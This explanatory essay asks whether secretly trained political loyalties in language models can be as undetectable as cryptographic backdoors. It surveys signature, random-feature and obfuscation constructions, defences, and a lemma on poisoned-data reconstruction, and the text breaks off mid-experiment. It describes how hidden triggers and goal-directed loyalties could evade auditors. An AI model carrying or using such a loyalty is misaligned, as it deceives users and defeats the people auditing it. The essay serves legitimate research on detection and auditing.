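# Whether political loyalties trained into language models resemble cryptographic backdoors

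## What a political loyalty and a backdoor are, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It learns its answers, and the rules behind them, from training examples; its developers write neither. Whoever controls the training can therefore make a model favour a politician, party, company or state without telling its users. Cryptographers have proved that no feasible test can find certain kinds of planted behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether a political loyalty can be undetectable in this way, partly because the word "loyalty" covers very different things.

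Two invented models illustrate the difference. The first, the slogan model, answers every question normally unless the message contains a password, in which case it prints a fixed slogan for a fictional politician named Marlow. The second, the steering model, has no password and helps Marlow whenever a chance comes up. For example, it leaves Marlow's worst answer out of a debate summary, puts a friendly profile first on a journalist's reading list, and writes a slightly dull speech for Marlow's opponent.

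### Secret loyalties and backdoors

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the *principal*, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which briefly summarises that work, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose. This excludes accidents, such as a model that drifts towards its maker's opinions because it has learned who made it (one possible explanation of why xAI's chatbot Grok looked up Elon Musk's views). The definition also excludes favouritism that a developer discloses in a published specification, which voters and journalists can at least debate.

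The principal may be a person, an organisation or a role, such as president. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay comparing planted goals with accidental ones, lists several forms the loyalty can take. A model may promote the principal's interests outright. It may work harder, or drop its usual limits, when a request seems to come from the principal. Or it may only rate the principal too favourably and accept their claims too readily.

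The same essay separates caring about a principal from caring about something the principal wants. A model that favours low taxes will help a low-tax party, but out of ideology rather than loyalty. If the party changed its position on taxes, a loyal model would still support it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, consider systematic ideological bias the least worrying kind of planted behaviour, because standard evaluations catch it fairly easily.

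A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition, called the *activation condition*. A narrow activation condition that the attacker has fixed in advance, such as a phrase or a secret key, is a *trigger*. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, uses *verifier* for the rule inside the model that distinguishes triggers from other inputs. The rule can be as crude as the presence of one word, or it can depend on a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern spread over many words.

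Backdoors and loyalties overlap. The slogan model is both a backdoor and a minimal secret loyalty. It differs from the steering model in how much the attacker had to specify beforehand. According to Kwon's post *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026), an attacker specifies both the trigger and the behaviour for a standard backdoor, but only a goal for a secret loyalty, leaving the model to work out what would serve that goal.

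### Activation breadth and action breadth

Kwon and colleagues describe this contrast with two scales. *Activation breadth* is the range of situations that set off the loyalty, from a single trigger to any situation the model judges suitable. *Action breadth* is the range of actions the model can then take, from one fixed output to whatever it judges useful. The slogan model is at the bottom of both scales, and the steering model is at the top.

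Two cases from the literature fall in between. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open models of three sizes to encourage a user with extreme views to act on them when doing so would benefit one particular politician. The models refuse when the politician is a different one, or when the condition is missing. They are *model organisms*, meaning models deliberately given a known flaw so that detection methods can be tried on them. The second case is a thought experiment in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on when the danger might become real. It describes a model loyal to Kim Jong Un that behaves well on 99% of queries but nudges the reader towards the North Korean government's framing whenever the topic is the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions.

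| Model | What sets it off | What it does | Activation breadth | Action breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan model (invented) | One password | Prints one slogan | Lowest | Lowest |
| Lamerton and Roger's models (built) | A user with extreme views that would help one politician | Encourages the user to act, in words that suit the conversation | Low | Low to middling |
| Pyongyang model (imagined) | Any conversation on a few topics | Shades its answers | Middling | Middling |
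| Steering model (invented) | Any situation it judges suitable | Whatever it judges useful | Highest | Highest |

These placements are rough, and a model can be high on one scale and low on the other. For example, a password could unlock a model that then pursues Marlow's interests with full freedom. Kwon treats this as a real possibility, in which the auditor faces the same problem as with any backdoor until the password arrives, and the model then reasons about its goal like any other loyal model. Much of the disagreement is about this combination of narrow activation and broad action.

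A broad trigger puts the attacker at greater risk of detection. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional coding assistant, subverted by Chinese intelligence, that plants subtle bugs only when it recognises American software. If it recognised American software too often, the developer's own evaluations might catch it. A secret passphrase would avoid that, but somebody would have to get it into each target's files, which in the scenario takes insiders at tens to hundreds of organisations. A political loyalty has the same problem, because a slogan that needs a password reaches only the voters to whom somebody has sent the password.

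### What an auditor can look at

A model consists mostly of *weights*, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Training* starts with arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them until the model's predictions come close to the examples it is given. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter round of training on a model that already works, using examples chosen to teach a particular manner or skill. Lamerton and Roger installed a loyalty in their model at this stage. *Poisoned data* are examples that someone slips in to plant a behaviour. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from a particular input, so they change with every word even though the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next.

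Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag a change to ordinary software, whereas poisoned data becomes part of a model's learned behaviour and may leave no obvious sign in the finished system. There is no line of code reading "favour Marlow" to find. An auditor can hope for a *trace*, which is a measurable difference from a comparable clean model, in behaviour or in activations, when the activation condition is absent. That absence matters because finding the slogan model without its password is much harder than finding the steering model while it is helping Marlow, and only a trace would allow it.

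An auditor with *black-box access* can send inputs and read outputs. *White-box access* adds the weights and activations. The cryptographic results depend heavily on which kind of access the auditor has. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses both terms for the detector's access, not the attacker's. A backdoor is *undetectable* under a given kind of access if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one better than by chance. In the black-box case, this means roughly that nobody without the key can find even one input on which the two models differ. Goldwasser and colleagues call that a relatively weak guarantee, since inspecting the model's internals might still reveal the backdoor. Their white-box guarantee is far stronger, because even a detector with a complete description of the model can do no better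 than guess.

Training data and training records are another source of evidence, but outsiders rarely get access to them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent auditors to have access to model internals, details of the training process, governance records and interviews with staff, with more access for audits meant to provide more assurance. They say most third-party assessments now rely on public information and publicly available products. Outside auditors of commercial models therefore usually have only black-box access, which is the level of access at which a loyalty or backdoor is easiest to hide.

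### Four tasks that "finding a backdoor" can mean

Kaneko distinguishes four tasks, and the proofs and experiments on backdoors make sense only with this distinction in mind. *Detecting* means establishing that somebody planted something, possibly without learning what. *Eliciting* means making the planted behaviour appear once. *Reconstructing* means recovering the activation condition well enough to predict which new inputs will set off the behaviour. *Removing* means making the behaviour stop.

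For the slogan model, elicitation, detection and reconstruction are nearly the same task. An auditor who stumbles on the password has elicited the slogan and detected the backdoor. If the password is the whole condition, the auditor has also reconstructed it, and a filter on that string will block the slogan. With a richer verifier, a single success helps the defender much less, because an attacker who knows the rule can produce a new trigger for each one the defender blocks. Kaneko therefore concentrates on reconstruction and proves results only for that task.

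By contrast, it is easy to get the steering model to say something kind about Marlow, but this proves almost nothing, since a clean model will do the same if a question leans that way. Lamerton and Roger found that when their auditors asked questions informed by full knowledge of the loyalty, models that had never received the loyalty training also gave loyal-looking answers. A *matched control* helps. This is a model or test case identical to the suspect one except for the loyalty or the principal, such as the same question with a rival's name in place of Marlow's. Even with a control, one pair of answers is weak evidence. Kwon notes that checking a suspected trigger takes one run of the model, whereas checking a suspected loyalty takes many tests across different contexts and a way to tell consistent favouritism from noise.

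A defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to every input, which can work if the defender knows roughly how much a trigger changes the input. They also show that one of their backdoors survives the kind of further training an owner might use to remove it. A proof that a backdoor is undetectable therefore doesn't settle whether an owner can remove it. Defenders may also have a proven way to reconstruct a trigger but never suspect that there is one.

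### Three positions

One camp holds that a loyalty must leave broad traces. This argument comes largely from Kwon, who states it more cautiously. To serve Marlow in unforeseen situations, a model has to represent who Marlow is and what Marlow wants, and it has to weigh whether to act, potentially on every input. It has to do this even when it decides not to act, and the weighing may show up in its activations. The auditor also has a short list of possible principals to check. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are perhaps 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if every technical insider at the leading laboratories is included. Kwon exempts loyalties activated by a password, because the model may not deliberate until it receives the password.

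A commenter on Kwon's post thought even this was too hopeful. The commenter argued that a capable model has already learned, from many examples in its training text, what the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a covert supporter would behave. An attacker would therefore only need to link a cue to this existing pattern, and finding the knowledge in a model would not be evidence of tampering. Kwon agreed about the knowledge but maintained that it is harder to train a lasting disposition to act on it than a simple link from trigger to output. Neither of them had measured how much harder.

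The opposing position is that an attacker can hide a loyalty behind a trigger as well as any other backdoor. The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues place no limit on the purpose a backdoor serves, and *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* observes that an attacker able to edit the weights could insert a cryptographic one. The position also has some experimental support, since Lamerton and Roger's scripted black-box audits found nothing in any of their models until the auditors knew the politician's name. This evidence is much weaker than a theorem of undetectability, which covers every efficient test, including those nobody has invented. The audits show only that certain tests failed, with 30 responses for each combination of model, method and level of knowledge.

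The remaining position is that the answer depends on how the loyalty got into the model and how much it is meant to do. Kaneko lists the routes by which a secret rule can reach a model: the labels on poisoned examples, training inputs tailored to the rule, the random numbers used in training, direct edits to the weights, a secret supplied along with the input, or an outside service that the model calls. The known cryptographic constructions depend on randomness or on direct control of the weights or the function. Kaneko argues that if the rule enters only through the labels on poisoned data, a white-box defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover it. How much the loyalty does matters because, as Goldwasser and colleagues note, undetectability requires backdoored inputs to be vanishingly rare in ordinary use. The slogan model can easily meet that requirement. It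 is hard to see how the steering model could, since such rare help would be of no use to Marlow.

### Why auditors' motives may not matter

Proposals for auditing models tend to focus on who does the auditing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that the bodies now able to test models for the United States government are part of the executive branch, which has good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign state or a company but little reason to look for loyalty to itself. It recommends that Congress create an evaluator outside the executive, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office. A further step could be to let rival parties each appoint an auditor, on the theory that Marlow's opponents would search hardest for a bias towards Marlow.

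This assumes that a motivated auditor can find what an indifferent one would miss. If no feasible test can find a loyalty, Marlow's opponents and friends would submit the same clean report, and the opponents' report would do more harm because the public would believe it. The Foundation for American Innovation also hopes that regular outside testing would let a laboratory under political pressure truthfully reply that it could not insert a loyalty without detection. If the loyalty can be undetectable, that reply is false. Protection would then have to come from controlling who can access the data and weights, and from verifying that the training ran as declared. If a loyalty always leaves traces, an opposition party with a list of names and enough queries might find it without the developer's cooperation. And if the method of installation determines whether a loyalty can be detected, the party's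 auditor should bargain for the training records before anything else.

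## What the undetectability theorems prove

Each undetectability theorem compares an honest way of producing a model with a dishonest one. The proof shows that anyone who could tell the resulting models apart could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. How much this matters for a political loyalty depends on the theorem's definition of honest training and on the planted behaviour.

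### The formal definition

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. Backdoor trains a model and returns it with a secret key. Activate takes an input and the key and returns a slightly altered input on which the model gives a different answer. They compare Backdoor with Train, the honest procedure that the client asked for. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to build a model for approving loans. The model does well on all the bank's test cases. The firm then sells applicants a service that changes a few digits of an application so that the model always approves it.

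Suppose somebody runs either Train or Backdoor in secret and hands the resulting model to a tester. The tester is an algorithm T that outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean". Its *advantage* is

|Pr[T(model from Backdoor) = 1] − Pr[T(model from Train) = 1]|.

A tester that guesses by flipping a coin has an advantage of 0, and one that is always right has an advantage of 1. The probabilities account for randomness in both training and the tester, since each training procedure can produce many different models.

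A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a number n, the *security parameter*, which roughly measures the length of the secrets involved. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. For example, 1/2ⁿ is negligible, and at n = 128 it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

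This definition is relative to Train. The same backdoored model might be indistinguishable from models produced by one honest training procedure but easy to tell apart from those produced by another. An auditor who doesn't know what the honest procedure was supposed to be cannot say which theorem, if any, applies.

### Hard problems and digital signatures

A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but if the primes are large enough, no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a practical amount of time. A function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse is called a *one-way function*. Nobody has proved that one exists. Cryptographers assume that certain problems are hard because long efforts to solve them efficiently have failed, so their theorems are conditional. They show that if a particular problem is hard, then a particular system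 is secure. Cryptographers usually prove this by *reduction*, which means showing how to turn any successful attack on the system into a fast solution to the hard problem.

A *digital signature* lets a reader check who approved a message. The signer generates two matched keys, keeps the signing key secret and publishes the verification key. The signer uses the signing key and the whole message to compute a signature, which is a string of bits. Anyone with the verification key can check whether a signature is valid for a given message. The scheme is secure if nobody without the signing key can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages of their own choosing. Cryptographers can build such schemes from any one-way function.

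An attacker can exploit the difference between the two keys. A program containing the verification key can recognise valid signatures, but someone who reads the whole program still can't make one.

### A backdoor for any model, hidden from black-box testers

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler backdoor that uses no cryptography. The network checks whether an input satisfies n fixed yes-or-no conditions and, if it does, outputs the attacker's answer instead of its own. The probability that an input satisfies them all by chance is 2⁻ⁿ, so random testing is very unlikely to find the backdoor when n is large. However, anyone who inspects the network can read off the conditions, and a large enough collection of triggered inputs would also reveal them.

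The full version replaces the conditions with a signature check. The model checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature on another part. If it is, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor exists for every training procedure and that no efficient black-box tester can detect it, assuming only that one-way functions exist.

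The original and backdoored models agree on every input that doesn't contain a valid signature, so a tester that finds a disagreement has forged a signature. A tester that finds no disagreement has seen only answers the original model would also give, so it has no basis for guessing which model it is testing. This proof works for any model because the construction doesn't use the model's internals.

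An auditor with white-box access may recognise the signature check, which the construction does nothing to disguise, and conclude that somebody planted a backdoor. Producing a trigger would still be infeasible. If the slogan model worked this way, an opposition party could prove that Marlow's model checks signatures but couldn't write a message that makes it print the slogan.

The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, meaning that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help an observer make new ones. A journalist who intercepted one of the campaign's signed messages could replay it to prove that the backdoor exists, but couldn't sign a different message, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

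### A backdoor hidden from white-box testers

The stronger theorem covers a much narrower class of models. Its main case is *random Fourier features*, a cheap way of training a simple classifier. The network has a single hidden layer, and the honest procedure draws that layer's weights at random from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and never adjusts them. It trains only the final weights w. For an input x, the classifier returns the sign of

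Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where each gᵢ is a list of random first-layer weights, each bᵢ is a random offset, and gᵢ·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

The attacker changes only the source of the random numbers. Using a secret list k as the key, the attacker draws each gᵢ from a distribution that looks Gaussian but makes gᵢ·k land very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −0.5. Adding k to an input then shifts the argument of every cosine by a whole number of turns plus a half, which reverses the cosine's sign. The sum therefore changes sign too, and a refusal becomes an approval. The code contains no signature check for an auditor to find, because the same formula runs on every input.

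Cryptographers call the doctored distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The points pile up in thin, evenly spaced layers along the secret direction, but look ordinary in every direction at right angles to it. Anyone who knows the secret direction can easily see the layers. Without it, telling the pancakes from a true Gaussian is at least as hard as certain problems about *lattices*, grids of points made by adding whole-number multiples of a few fixed vectors. One such problem is to estimate the shortest distance between any two grid points. This is easy on a sheet of graph paper, but in hundreds of dimensions no known efficient algorithm can do it to the required accuracy, even on a quantum computer. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on that difficulty.

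The reduction relies on the rest of the training being honest. Suppose a tester could tell backdoored classifiers from clean ones. Someone with random-looking vectors of unknown origin could use them as the first layer, finish the training normally, and give the classifier to the tester. The tester's answer would reveal where the vectors came from, which would break the lattice assumption.

The guarantee holds even if the tester receives every weight, all the training data and the random numbers that the firm used. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a client could receive a backdoored model even with proof that the firm ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, unless somebody also certified that the random numbers were random. They prove a similar result for another kind of network with one random hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption. In *Implementing a White-Box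 Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) wrote working code for the Fourier-features construction. Their statistical tests detected no difference from clean models, but they did not attempt to reproduce the lattice argument on which the guarantee depends.

This backdoor has two weaknesses that the signature version lacks. It is replicable, since anyone with both an original input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to get the key. The key also gives its holder no special power over the model, even when the backdoor is perfectly hidden. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that do better than the planted one.

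Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deeper networks that avoids this problem. The first layer must again be random and frozen, and it must compress n input numbers into a smaller number m. The later layers can learn freely as long as they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The key lets its holder take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as nearly identical. Nobody else can feasibly do this if lattice problems are hard. Even a tester with unlimited computing power gains an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the layer compressed its input ten-thousandfold, the advantage would be on the order of 1%. They also describe an efficient test that achieves roughly this advantage, so the backdoor is not quite undetectable in the strict sense defined above.

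### Obfuscated networks and language models

The signature backdoor fails against a white-box auditor because the auditor can see the signature check. An attacker might hope to hide the check by *obfuscation*, which makes a program's code unintelligible while keeping its behaviour the same and its speed similar. The standard formal version, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient tester can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Cryptographers have constructed it from well-studied hardness assumptions, but the constructions are far too slow for practical use.

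On its own, this guarantee doesn't cover backdoors, because a backdoored program and a clean one give different outputs on the trigger. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) solve this problem in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* with a *pseudorandom generator*. This function stretches a random seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random ones. The backdoored program stores one such output and switches to the attacker's behaviour only if the input contains a seed that generates it.

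The proof replaces the stored string, which the generator produced from a seed, with a truly random one. There are 2^(2λ) possible strings, but the generator can produce at most 2^λ of them, so a random string almost certainly has no seed. The switch then can't be activated, and the program behaves exactly like the clean one. Obfuscation makes these two programs indistinguishable to an efficient tester, and the generator makes the program with the random string indistinguishable from the backdoored one. No efficient tester can therefore distinguish the clean program from the backdoored one. Adding a signature check also makes the backdoor non-replicable.

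A neural network can be converted into a circuit of simple logical operations and back, with a small loss of precision. Kalavasis and colleagues use this to extend the argument to networks trained by any method, provided the honest firm obfuscates its models too. They argue that firms have reason to do this to protect trade secrets and private training data. But the condition makes obfuscation part of Train, so the theorem compares an obfuscated backdoored network with an obfuscated clean one, and neither need resemble a newly trained network. Bogdanov and colleagues call the obfuscated clean models contrived. A government worried about loyalties could also refuse to buy obfuscated models, in which case the theorem would not apply.

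The attack on ordinary networks hides its trigger in the least significant digits of the input, which text doesn't have. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume a *steganographic function*, a way to hide a string of bits in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning. They don't construct one, and they leave non-replicability for language models to future work. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) also builds cryptography into language models but doesn't prove that the backdoor is undetectable.

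In the language-model version, the delivered program contains two complete language models, one honest and one malicious, and the concealed bits determine which one answers. The construction does not limit what the malicious model does, so it could be the steering model. For obfuscated models, this gives a mathematical basis to the exception Kwon makes for password-activated loyalties.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

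An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still be able to recognize a trigger in an input and block it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has the full description of a model and must decide whether one particular input is a trigger. They chose this task because earlier proofs showed that detecting a backdoor without a suspect input can be infeasible.

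The setup is a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and a clean function f from some class of functions. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. Next, the attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class, which must disagree with f on the trigger but agree with it on all but a small fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with its trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the clean and backdoored cases symmetric, and then no defender could do better than guess.

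A class of functions is defendable in this sense if it is *efficiently learnable*, meaning that a fast algorithm can closely approximate any function in the class from random examples. The defender labels a modest number of random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from those labels, and compares the two functions' outputs on the incoming input. Because the backdoor affects so few ordinary inputs, the labels are probably all clean, and the new function predicts the clean model's output. A disagreement therefore suggests a trigger. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the result reliable.

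A rarer trigger is harder to find by black-box testing, but it helps the defender in this game because it lets the defender use a larger uncorrupted sample. With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of error is proportional to ε multiplied by the *VC dimension* of the class, up to the point where the defender can only guess. The VC dimension, a measure of the class's flexibility, is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

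Some classes, such as *decision trees*, have an even quicker defence. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. On uniformly random inputs, a defender can catch triggers by checking whether an input led to an unusually long series, because a small tree can single out a rare input only through many questions. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it is based on how the function reached its answer. They hope to find similar defences for richer classes.

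For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, by contrast, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Polynomial-size circuits are those whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. In the proof, the clean function produces bits that look random to anyone without its key. The attacker flips the bit at the trigger and obfuscates the resulting program to hide the correct bit. The defender has the whole program and the trigger, but sees only a random-looking bit that might be right or wrong.

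Neural networks can compute anything that such circuits can, so no efficient monitor can be guaranteed to work on every network. Monitoring a real chatbot would be somewhat easier, because a fixed slogan for Marlow is recognisably odd, unlike a reversed random bit, although a slightly slanted debate summary might not be. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender with the original key could easily catch their backdoor, and they suggest that access to the training process might similarly help with real models.

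### What the theorems leave out

| Result | Tester's access | Assumption | Kind of model | Planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Black-box | One-way functions exist | Any classifier or numerical predictor | Output chosen by the attacker |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | White-box, with training data | Lattice problems are hard | One random hidden layer | Reversed classification |
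| Bogdanov and colleagues | White-box, unlimited computing | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems to stop others using it | Deep network with a frozen random first layer | Nearly equal outputs for very different inputs |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, networks | White-box | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | Obfuscated network | Output chosen by the attacker |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, language models | White-box | The same, plus a steganographic function | Obfuscated language model | Switch to a second model |
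| Christiano and colleagues, defence succeeds | White-box, with the suspect input | None | Efficiently learnable class | Changed answer on a random trigger |
| Christiano and colleagues, defence fails | White-box, with the suspect input | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | Polynomial-size circuits | One reversed bit |

None of these results shows that a backdoored language model's weights would look like those of an ordinarily trained one. The random-features backdoor is indistinguishable from honest training only because the honest learner leaves its first layer random, which gives the attacker a known distribution to imitate. Pre-training a language model adjusts every layer, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of the resulting weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) raises this objection to the 2022 constructions and, according to Bogdanov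 and colleagues, proves a form of undetectability for pre-trained image classifiers.

The constructions in these theorems don't produce goal-directed conduct either. Most of the planted behaviours consist of a single altered output. The malicious language model in the obfuscation result could pursue a goal, but the attacker has to obtain that model by other means, and the theorem hides only the mechanism that activates it. Once the trigger arrives, anyone who sees the malicious model's answers can inspect them like any others. The theorems don't hide a loyalty that has no trigger, such as the steering model's.

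The theorems also don't claim that ordinary training would produce such a backdoor, since the attacker always controls the model itself or its random numbers. Language models start from random weights, but Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in those weights could survive training. They also expect that poisoned data would not achieve white-box undetectability, because existing statistical tests can often detect the traces it leaves. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, though they find it much more plausible that a trained model could be hard to read in a looser sense. Lamerton and Roger installed a loyalty by fine-tuning on examples. None of these proofs covers that method, and Kaneko's result about reconstructing triggers is more directly relevant to it.

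## Whether training can install a trigger that no one can reconstruct

An attacker who plants a backdoor through training examples relies on the model to learn the verifier from them, rather than writing it into the model directly. Kaneko argues that this rules out one kind of secrecy, because a defender with as many labelled examples as the model could learn the verifier too. The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. The proof is short, though, and much of the result depends on how the paper defines poisoning and reconstruction.

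### Poisoning through labels alone

Kaneko treats the verifier as a function V that returns 1 if an input is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. Installation is *poisoning-based* if V influences training only through labels. The attacker collects inputs, labels each one with the value of V, and trains on the labelled set. In practice, the label is the response the model is trained to give, either the planted output for a trigger or a normal answer for any other input. The model's architecture, its starting weights and the random numbers used in training must be independent of V.

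Under this definition, the attacker may run the training and fill the data with triggers, provided that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is meant to work. The definition also covers poisoned preference data, where each example marks one of two answers as better, because a program could compute such comparisons from a labelled set. According to Kaneko, backdoors of this general type dominate the literature on language models.

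The defender has white-box access, knows everything about the training procedure except V, and has labelled examples from the attacker's distribution. To reconstruct V, the defender only has to find a function that agrees with it on nearly all inputs from that distribution. This function may be another neural network that nobody can read, so the defender can succeed without being able to explain the rule in words.

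### Installing a rule amounts to learning it

Suppose the attacker wants the slogan model to praise Marlow whenever a message mentions both a lighthouse and a bicycle, instead of when it contains the password. The attacker labels 1,000 messages by this rule, 100 of them triggers, and fine-tunes the model on them. On new messages from the same source, the model prints the slogan for 95% of triggers and, by mistake, for 2% of other messages.

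The attacker has now trained a classifier for the secret rule, even if they didn't intend to. Anyone can classify a message by typing it in and checking whether the slogan appears, and the result will be wrong for 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.3% of messages.

Kaneko's Lemma 1 states this in general. Let Train(S) be the model that results from training on a labelled set S, and let B(M, x) be an efficient check that returns 1 if model M's backdoor fires on input x. The classifier is

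h(x) = B(Train(S), x),

and its error rate is at most

ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0],

where ε₁ is the largest allowed share of triggers that fail to fire and ε₀ the largest allowed share of other inputs that fire by mistake. The procedure takes labelled examples, runs in reasonable time and returns a function close to V, having used no other information about V. That is the definition of a learning algorithm.

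A defender with 1,000 labelled messages of their own can run the same training, without looking inside the suspect model, and expect a classifier about as good as the attacker's. The rates of missed triggers and false alarms both matter, because a model that printed the slogan in reply to every message would catch every trigger without having learned the rule. Overall accuracy would be misleading when triggers are rare, since a classifier that always answered "not a trigger" would be right nearly all the time.

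If an efficient algorithm can learn V from examples, the defender can reconstruct V with no more examples than the attacker used. If no such algorithm exists, no efficient poisoning procedure can install V, because a procedure that succeeded would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning V. The lemma rules out what Kaneko calls *cryptographic asymmetry*, in which an attacker can install a rule with a feasible number of examples but every efficient defender, also given a feasible number, almost always fails to approximate it.

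Christiano and colleagues proved that some circuits cannot be defended against backdoors. Their proof does not show that training can install a trigger no one can reconstruct, because the attacker in it never has to teach the function by example.

If the rule is only a list of unrelated passwords, the guarantee is weaker than it may sound. A defender who has seen half the list can't predict the other half, so "as many examples as the attacker used" means nearly all the passwords.

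Recognising triggers also differs from being able to make them, as the signature backdoor shows. Kaneko's result concerns recognition, so it doesn't by itself rule out a poisoned model whose triggers only the attacker can make. Such a model would first have to learn signature checking from examples during fine-tuning, which seems unlikely because fine-tuning failed to teach a much simpler rule in Kaneko's experiments. The distinction hardly matters for the lighthouse rule, because a defender who can recognise triggers can write messages and test them until one works.

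### Why a secret key doesn't help

An attacker might try to make the rule depend on a secret key. The model could accept only messages that carry a valid *HMAC*, a short code calculated from the message and the key. Kaneko replies that the key has to reach the model somehow. If it arrives with the input, for example in the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, a white-box defender can read it there. If it is in the weights, it got there through training, and under the definition of poisoning it can only have come through the labels, so Lemma 1 applies as before. Randomness in how the model picks its words doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can observe where the random numbers come from.

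The part about reading the key assumes that the defender sees every input the model needs to run. That is realistic for a company that operates the model and keeps logs, but an auditor who examines Marlow's model before the campaign has sent anyone a password has no inputs from which to read the key.

### Routes that remain open

The lemma does not apply to the cryptographic constructions, which use other routes. The table follows Kaneko's classification, which also includes Rando and Tramèr's attack on preference data.

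| Route by which the rule reaches the model | Example | Property claimed | Does Lemma 1 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | Triggers based on sentence structure, style or word statistics | Evades particular detectors | Yes |
| Poisoned preferences | Rando and Tramèr | Survives later training | Yes |
| Secret supplied with the input | A key in the standing instructions | None | Not needed, since the defender can read the key |
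| Randomness in training | Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Undetectable with white-box access | No |
| Direct changes to the model | Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Undetectable with black-box access | No |
| Direct changes to the weights | Draguns and colleagues, cryptographic circuits | Defenders can't elicit the behaviour | No |
| Direct choice of the function | Christiano and colleagues | Defenders can't recognise triggers | No |
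| Training inputs optimised against a key | No known cryptographic example | None | No |
| An outside service that the model calls | A remote signature check | None | No |

The lemma doesn't cover optimised inputs, because the choice of inputs then carries information that the labels don't. Optimised inputs also no longer resemble the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness this way, but doesn't prove that none could. An outside service is excluded because the rule isn't in the model, so the defender has to control what the model can connect to. The more recent construction by Bogdanov and colleagues counts as an attack on randomness, because it needs a doctored random first layer.

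The available routes depend on who the attacker is. A campaign that slips examples into another company's training set controls some labels and inputs, but not the weights or the random numbers. A developer loyal to Marlow controls everything. The lemma constrains such a developer only if someone can verify that the training was honest in every respect except the labels.

### Experiments on four models

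Kaneko tested the two cases on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of sixteen whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, written out as text. Each rule multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results, and took the remainder after division by 1,024. A list was a trigger if the remainder was 512 or more, which is true of half of all lists.

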